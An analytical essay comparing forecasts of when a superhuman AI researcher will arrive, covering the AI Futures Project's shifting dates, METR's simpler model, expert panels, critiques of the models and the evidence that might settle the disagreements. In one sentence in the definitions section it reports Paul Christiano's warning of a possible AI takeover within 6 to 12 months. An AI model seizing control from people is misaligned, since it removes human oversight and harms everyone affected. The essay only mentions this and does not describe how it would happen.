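No company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) yet, and forecasts of when one will arrive have moved by years in both directions since April 2025. The most detailed dates come from the AI Futures Project, where Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland usually give separate estimates. The table also includes a simple model from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* and the results of two panels in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

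| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Median, with any 80% interval | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | SAR | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | Superhuman coder in March 2027; no growth in training compute |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | SIAR | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | Same |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | ASI | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | Same |
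| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2032 (mid-2027 to 2085) | Unclear whether it allows for a deliberate slowdown |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | December 2030 | Same |
| January 2026 | Lifland | TED-AI | January 2035 | Same |
| February 2026 | METR | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 | Computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Unclear whether it allows for a deliberate slowdown |
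| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Same |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | The milestone comes this century |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
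| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Same |

### What the April 2025 dates assume

The April 2025 dates assume that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, so they are forecasts only of how long the later steps would take. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI at the time was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

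Several newspapers later overlooked this and compared 2027, which the group had considered the most likely year, with a median from a newer model. When a forecast includes many possible late dates, its most likely year comes well before its median, so the comparison exaggerated how much later the forecasts had moved.

The early ends of the three intervals are only three months apart, but the late ends are more than 70 years apart. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the step from a superhuman coder to a SAR would take about 0.3 years. The estimate from four forecasts collected by FutureSearch was 0.55 years, with an upper end of 2.1. The later steps could take far longer because the forecast holds training compute fixed. If software improvements became hard to find, a real company would buy more chips, but the company in this calculation could not.

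### How the forecasts moved, and why

In the summer of 2025, the forecasts began to move later. In July, Lifland moved the TED-AI median to 2033 after correcting errors in the original model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. By August, Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2029.

In December, the group replaced its model. With every input at its median value, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project roughly divides the five-year difference as follows:

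| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counts as an input to research | 1 year |
| New values for other inputs, mostly about coding ability | 1 year |

Most of this delay came from changes to the model, not from new evidence. The old model left out diminishing returns, so in that model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even after researchers had used up the easy discoveries. A programming error also inflated the estimate of how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived. The clearest effect of new evidence was a delay of about 0.6 years, because coding ability had improved more slowly than the old model predicted.

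The group measured coding ability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, both less than the change in the model's forecast. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model and had already added time for unknown mistakes.

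The new model also predicts that the later steps will typically take longer. It gives a 38% chance that the time from superhuman coder to ASI will be as short as the old median of about a year. But it also makes very slow outcomes less likely, because it lets companies add chips. Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from an automated coder to ASI within one year and a 60% chance within three.

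In April 2026, the forecasts moved earlier, this time mostly because of evidence. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved up by about a year and a half. Both forecasters' medians for TED-AI moved up by about the same amount, which implies roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. According to the AI Futures Project, new models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

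Part of Kokotajlo's shift came from a changed assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. On a simple exponential trend, this removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate, which is roughly a third of the shift.

The August update changed the method more than the dates. It added two ways to predict when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI company revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers. The AI Futures Project prefers coding uplift. In its simple version of this method, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to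 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. With the 3.6-month doubling time implied by Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The group decided that its future forecasts would assume progress as fast as technically feasible. Some of its earlier forecasts may have allowed for government intervention, so dropping that possibility could explain part of any shift to earlier dates since then.

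The large shift in November came from new evidence, mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI alone was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had implied a less than 4% chance of this by November. The group looked for the error in its model but reached no firm conclusion.

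The same finding changed the group's comparison of real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the group judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, and AI's contribution to research was among the measures furthest behind. By November, it put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

### The extrapolations of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues used six methods to date the SAR:

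| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the observed acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
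| Exponential growth in labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The method assumes that AI's research taste will keep improving at its recent, faster pace without accelerating further. The two dates differ because only one allows for uncertainty in the inputs.

The date depends on the AI's starting point. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the group's model and reports that AI gains 3 standard deviations of taste for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. At twice that pace, it would gain the same amount in six months. The best of 1,000 researchers is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so an AI with median taste in September 2026 would match that researcher in roughly six months, around March 2027. An AI that started two standard deviations below the median would take until about July 2027.

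**Filtered runs.** The group ran the full model with many different inputs and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September, and further automation keeps raising the pace. Both favour an early date, so this method gives February 2027.

The dates became later when the group also required AI's effect to have been 1.2-fold in May. Growth from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold in six months is fast, but AI's effect had grown even faster in the typical run that met only the November condition.

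The evidence on the starting point is mixed, since the results of *TasteVal* support an early date and those of *TASTE* do not.

**Uplift per point of capability.** The group assumed that each new point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds more to software uplift than the last, and extended that growth in a straight line. If Anthropic's staff reported their labour uplift accurately, the projected date is December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, the whole speed-up happened within twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the date moves forward to July.

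In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence is about a year away if AI can drive accelerating progress through software alone, and the group infers a SAR sometime in 2027. Davidson is less sure that software alone would be enough. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence for earlier full automation but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence.

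METR's report convinced Davidson that gains in capability add much more research labour than expected. The report only slightly changed Davidson's view of how far extra labour can speed up research without more computing power. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of chips will cap progress at several times today's speed.

**Automation levels.** Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. How soon that share approaches 100% depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through the two points reaches 100% around February 2028, while an S-shaped curve reaches 99% as early as June 2027. The group's date of late 2027, which uses Anthropic's data on several levels of automation, falls between the two. But Claude leads tasks under human supervision, so even 100% would not show that the company could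 do without its researchers.

The labour uplift method gives the latest date. That date could be too late, because the method leaves out any further acceleration from automation, or too early, because staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. It also depends on how much labour uplift a SAR would provide, which nobody has observed. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in April and about 12 in October. If the reported uplift kept tripling every six months, it would reach 100 around the end of September 2027 and 500 around June 2028.

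The six dates are not independent, since most of the methods draw on Anthropic's data or METR's analysis of it.

### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR built a model with 8 inputs in about 15 hours because the AI Futures Model, with 33, was hard to understand and depended heavily on assumptions about time horizons. One of those assumptions, about whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR describes the simpler model with two equations. The first gives the speed at which software efficiency *S* improves:

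speed of improvement = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do 90% of all tasks, each remaining one gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

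The second equation largely determines the date. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, and raising the share from 50% to 73% takes a 17-fold gain in effective compute. Going from 37.5% to 99% therefore takes a gain of about two million-fold. Kwa starts with software improving fivefold and computing power growing 2.6-fold each year, which together increase effective compute 13-fold. At that rate, AI would reach 99% in late 2031. Growth slows later in the model, which pushes the median into 2032.

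Kwa is unsure how much effective compute is needed for automation. The same calculation gives the end of 2028 if going from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold gain, and mid-2034 if it takes a 67-fold gain. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

A company at Kwa's 99% would not have a SAR by the AI Futures Project's test, even though its researchers would be 100 times as productive. Every task in the model is necessary, so the company would get nothing done without its human staff. The model also excludes superhuman research taste and full automation, which Kwa describes as deliberately conservative.

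The forecast also predates most of 2026. By the rough calculation above, labour uplift should have been about 2.2 in October. If it was 4 to 10, as Cotra estimates, automation was one to two years ahead of the model's schedule, and the date of 99% automation would move to 2030 or 2031. If extra experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, an uplift of 2 to 3 would be enough to explain the rest, and automation would be roughly on schedule.

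### Differences of definition and real disagreements

The widest gap, two decades, is between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panels. The difference between their milestones doesn't easily explain it. The panels considered AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals, which is a lower standard of skill than TED-AI's top experts. However, AI has to meet that standard in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas TED-AI has to cover only virtually all cognitive tasks. If TED-AI arrived in 2028, the panels' milestone could still be 20 years away only if AI fell short of the panels' standard in a few occupations for that long.

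Timing explains some of the difference, because the panels answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report. But the AI Futures Project's medians for TED-AI at that time were roughly 2029 and 2033, still 14 to 21 years earlier than the panels' medians. The panels' medians also assume that the milestone arrives by 2100, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Most of the gap is therefore a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

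The wording of a question can change the answers by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. An AI that could do every task better than people should be able to do every job, so it is hard to believe both answers consistently. The group concludes that most experts haven't thought deeply about such forecasts and gives their dates little weight. For comparison, a combined forecast from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030.

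Patel's revised forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is also hard to compare with the others, because people use the word differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses it for AI that can fully automate AI research or do all digital tasks, which corresponds to a SAR or TED-AI. The AI Futures Project's definition of ASI requires much more. Some forecasts concern more than capability. The AI researcher Paul Christiano warns of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, which would also depend on how AI systems behave.

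Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project thinks one is likely that year. The disagreement is small but real, since both use the same definition of a SAR and have seen the same report. If there were no slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

A larger disagreement concerns judgement that is hard to check. ronbodkin divides research taste into two skills. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold at large scale, which a company can test and train for. The other is knowing whether a better score means an AI is actually more useful. If both skills improve at the same rate, ronbodkin's version of the model puts TED-AI in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. If the second improves only a sixth as fast, the date moves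 to February 2029.

Naam's objection that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research also affects forecast dates. At an 80% success rate, the same models complete tasks on benchmarks that are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If that gap stayed constant and time horizons doubled every four months, AI would reach any given task length in real work 20 or 21 months later than on benchmarks. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. The objection applies most directly to forecasts based on time horizons, the AI Futures Project's main method until August 2026.

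## How much weight forecasts of the higher tiers can bear

Kokotajlo and Lifland base their estimate for the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) on their estimate for the step before it. They use both to estimate the step to artificial superintelligence (ASI). An error in an early estimate therefore affects every later date and grows with each step.

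### How one guess spreads through the tiers

One early guess is how long human researchers, without AI help, would need to get from an automated median researcher to a SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland put this at 5 years, with an 80% interval from 1 to 25. In the table, only that guess varies, and every other input stays at its median, including the software uplifts of 25, 250 and 2,000.

| Guess | SAR to SIAR, humans alone | SIAR to ASI, humans alone | SAR to ASI, calendar time with AI |
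|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 years | 4.4 years | 16 days |
| 5 years | 19 years | 80 years | 5 months |
| 10 years | 60 years | 560 years | 1.9 years |
| 25 years | 390 years | 18,000 years | 36 years |

Raising the guess from 5 years to 10 multiplies the estimated work in the last step by seven. Across the whole interval, the guess varies by a factor of 25 and the calendar time by a factor of more than 800.

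The guess has this effect because the calculation raises a factor based on it to a power. If the step from the median researcher to a SAR multiplies total research effort by some factor, the next step multiplies it by that factor squared and the last step by that factor cubed, so the three steps together multiply it by the factor to the sixth power. With a guess of 5 years, the factor is 1.5, and 1.5⁶ is about 11. With a guess of 10 years, the factor is 2, and 2⁶ is 64.

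The same guess determines both later steps, so an error in it makes both too long or both too short. If the steps had separate inputs, an overestimate in one might cancel an underestimate in another.

The published intervals also leave out uncertainty about the uplifts. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a single value for each uplift, and they list this among the limitations they had no time to fix. If all three uplifts were half as large, every calendar time in the table would double, adding five months to the 5-year case and 36 years to the 25-year case.

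### What the FutureSearch forecasters expected

Three forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates for the step from a SAR to a SIAR, assuming a SAR arrives in 2027.

| Forecast | Work for humans alone (80% interval) | Calendar time with AI (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) |
| FutureSearch | 11.5 years (1.75 to 27) | 1 year (0.1 to 2.1) |

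For calendar time, the top of Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval is 1,400 times the bottom, compared with 21 times for FutureSearch. The top figure of 56 years may be a misprint. At the forecast's own uplifts, 380 years of human work would take about six years, and its interval for the SIAR date ends in 2034. A figure of 5.6 years would fit both, though the top of the interval would still be 140 times the bottom.

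The widths of the intervals reflect a disagreement about whether progress might stall. FutureSearch left only a 10% chance that the step would take more than about two years. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected it to be faster in the typical case, but they also thought a delay of many years was quite possible, so their median of 0.3 years gives only part of their view without the interval. FutureSearch's narrower interval doesn't mean that its forecasters knew more, since nobody had any data on SIARs and three people can agree because they share the same assumptions.

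The two groups also disagreed about how much AI would speed up the work. FutureSearch expected the step to need less work than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but to take three times as long. Dividing median work by median time gives an average speed-up of about 12 for FutureSearch and 63 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. This method is crude, but the two ends of the FutureSearch intervals give similar speed-ups, 13 and 18. All three FutureSearch figures are below 25, the speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected at the start of the step. So the outside forecasters at FutureSearch apparently doubted the speed-ups that the main forecast treats as exact.

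### How the models have done so far

Older models mostly predicted dates that now look too late. In 2020, Cotra used the computing power needed to train something like a human brain to estimate when AI would reach human level. In 2023, Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model, with updated data, gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

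Critics thought the model behind the *AI 2027* dates had the opposite problem. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed critique of the part that predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive. That part extends the trend in METR's time horizon. In one of its main versions, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The time horizon then becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. titotal found another accelerating curve that fitted METR's eleven data points about as well but gave a time horizon of only a few months in 2030. When titotal ran the forecasters' model backwards, it implied that research had sped up by about two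 thirds since 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied later that year in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They blamed the poor fit to past data on a programming error, and fixing it moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder back by nine months. The accelerating curve then fitted past data much better, but they called this luck because they had not checked the fit before publishing. They also made corrections suggested by a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. Together, the changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

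They rejected the main objection, however, and said they should have given the accelerating curve more weight. They argue that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so a trend that gets there with finite effective compute must accelerate at some point. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't support choosing 10% per doubling or assuming that the acceleration starts now. The predicted date depends heavily on both.

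The group's next model has the same weakness. Changing the equivalent input can move its forecast date for an automated coder by 21 years, and Thomas Kwa of METR thinks time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that input precisely.

These disputes concern coding, where forecasters at least have a trend to extend. The steps above a SAR have no data points at all.

The *AI 2027* scenario also made predictions that people can now check. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. The result depends on how they combine the predictions, since weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, had already given an average of 75% and a median of 84%. By November, the scenario looked too slow on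 one important measure, because METR's report on Anthropic suggested that AI was speeding up progress several months earlier than predicted.

The clearest failure was a forecast by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote in August that better modelling and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they inferred a 1.7-fold acceleration, to which they had assigned less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of their forecast.

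If METR's estimate is right, it should considerably reduce trust in the model, although the estimate may be too high and an unlikely result doesn't prove a model wrong. Suppose someone was 90% sure of the model in August and thought such an acceleration had a 30% chance of happening if the model was wrong. By Bayes' rule, they should be only about 55% sure of it after November.

Lifland and colleagues still used this model for the earliest of their new dates for a SAR, keeping only the simulations that matched the observed acceleration. This is reasonable if those simulations sped up for the same reason Anthropic did. But if part of the real speed-up came from extra experiment compute that METR credited to AI, the simulations probably overestimate something else, such as AI's research taste, and their dates are probably too early.

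Testing the models on older data can't solve this problem because, as Kwa points out, the models are mainly supposed to predict the automation of research, and AI did very little of the research before 2025.

### The case for modelling anyway

The forecasters don't claim much certainty. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that their takeoff forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The AI Futures Project says that only some inputs to its newer model are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo says he doesn't trust that model very much for the date of full automation, and trusts it even less for the speed of progress afterward.

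Kokotajlo and Lifland still publish numbers because people have to act on some expectation of the future. Lifland's example is deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over decades. Someone who ignores AI when deciding has in effect assumed that advanced AI is far away. They conclude that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

A published model is also easier to correct than an intuition. titotal could find the programming error because the code was public, and the forecasters could then calculate how much difference it made. Readers can replace assumptions they don't believe. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, another reader of the code describes setting the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious.

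Models are also useful for making conditional claims. For example, fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips slows down if *r* is below 1. This is true whether full automation comes in 2027 or 2047, and it shows which quantity to measure.

The case against relying on these forecasts is that readers remember the dates and forget the conditions. titotal objects more broadly, in Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, that people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong theoretical or empirical support. A forecast of "November 2027" looks precise even when its main inputs are guesses. A statement like "38% of simulations accelerate" also looks precise, but the percentage depends on the input ranges the forecasters chose.

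The link between the *AI 2027* story and its calculations was also looser than many readers probably assumed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. They helped to space out the milestones, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland also says that adding detail to a scenario makes it more useful to argue with but less likely to come true.

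It isn't clear whether the models have improved on their makers' intuition. In December 2025, the new model predicted slower progress than Kokotajlo intuitively expected. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. Eleven months later, he and his colleagues expected a SAR in 2027, which was much closer to his original intuition.

Lifland had chosen a later date than the April 2025 model gave, and that December he was glad he had. But he was comparing the old model with the new one rather than with actual events. By November 2026 the old dates looked less unreasonable. Nobody will know whether he was right until a superhuman coder exists or the dates have passed.

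The newer model gave a 43% chance of going from an automated coder to ASI within three years. Lifland adjusted this output too, raising it to 60%, partly because the model leaves out automation of chip production and the wider economy. This is a sensible use of a model, since he states the calculation and the adjustment separately. But the accuracy of the 60% figure depends on his judgement as much as on the model.

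On balance, the modelling is worth having. For the higher tiers, it is mainly useful for working out what follows if research taste improves quickly or chips run short. The median dates for a SIAR or ASI add little to that, because a reasonable change in one input can move them by decades.

### Which claims have good support

The claim about the current pace has the best support, because METR measured it. The measurement has limits, including the redactions, but it is reasonable to believe that Anthropic's progress has accelerated substantially. The share of the acceleration due to AI is less certain, because METR estimated it by judgement.

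Forecasts for the date of a SAR are weaker, but they extend real trends, and we will soon be able to check them against events. The six dates from Lifland and colleagues span less than a year and a half, which is too narrow a range for methods that mostly share the same data. Kwa's simpler model gave a date several years later, and Kwa puts little weight on the exact year. The evidence is therefore good enough to take seriously the possibility of a SAR within the next few years, but not to predict the quarter.

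Claims about the speed of progress after a SAR have much less support. Nobody has seen AI do all of the research at any company, so forecasters can't extend a trend. They don't know whether better research taste alone would make progress speed up or slow down on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a related point about the step from a SAR to TED-AI. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI research may be automated soon, but think that AI will then lack data from other fields. METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research, not about the lack of such data, so it shouldn't change their minds.

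Estimates of the ceiling's height have the weakest support. There is decent evidence that the best human researchers are below it, but the specific figures come from analogies and very rough guesses. Even a thousandfold error in these estimates might go unnoticed until AI reached the ceiling, whereas an error about the current pace would probably show up within a year or two.

### Why new evidence may not settle the argument

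More data won't necessarily settle the disagreement about how fast and how far AI will advance. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, most participants with strong views belonged to one of two groups. One expected rapid progress to superintelligence, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than humans in some important areas. Both groups could explain away evidence that seemed to contradict their views.

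For example, AI models at the time had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. The second group could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the first could answer that the models only needed better software tools. Likewise, the first group could point out that AI was automating more and more research tasks. The second could answer that these tasks were the easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress on them would only bring AI to the next obstacle sooner.

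METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz counts this among the reasons to expect further acceleration. But Toner and colleagues had warned ten months earlier that when nobody has seen a bottleneck yet, it is hard to tell whether none exists or one just hasn't started to matter.

The most useful observations are therefore those that the two sides predict differently. The table lists several, mostly adapted from the indicators that Toner and colleagues propose.

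| Observation | If progress keeps accelerating | If progress levels off |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers do once AI takes over their tasks | They have less and less left to do | They keep finding necessary work that AI can't do |
| AI's progress from engineering to running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy | Each stage takes less time than the last | Progress stalls at ideas or strategy |
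| Who designs the experiments that get the most computing power | Increasingly AI | Still mostly people |
| Software progress while experiment compute stays flat | It continues to speed up | It slows down |
| Data that AI needs to learn a new field | Less with each generation | About as much as before |

The first observation is probably the most informative. Human researchers could remain essential even while progress is very fast, if each advance creates new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Toner and colleagues call this the "expanding pie" model. Speed alone can't distinguish this scenario from a run-up to full automation, but a record of how researchers spend their time could. The last observation matters most for the step from a SAR to TED-AI, since an AI that needs little data can move to other fields quickly.

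Some of this evidence may come too late to be useful. Toner and colleagues expect little data on the hardest parts of research until shortly before full automation. In January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for having research ideas or setting strategy. *TasteVal* and similar tests have since begun to cover research ideas, but there is still no good way to measure how well AI sets strategy. Most of the other evidence is inside AI companies, which may prefer not to share it.

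Forecasters can make new evidence more useful by saying beforehand how they would react to it. In December 2025, for example, Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect AI to arrive sooner if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it at most doubled. He gave no such test for the speed of progress after full automation. He expected almost no evidence on that question within a year, and thought the choice of model would matter more than any new measurement of its inputs.
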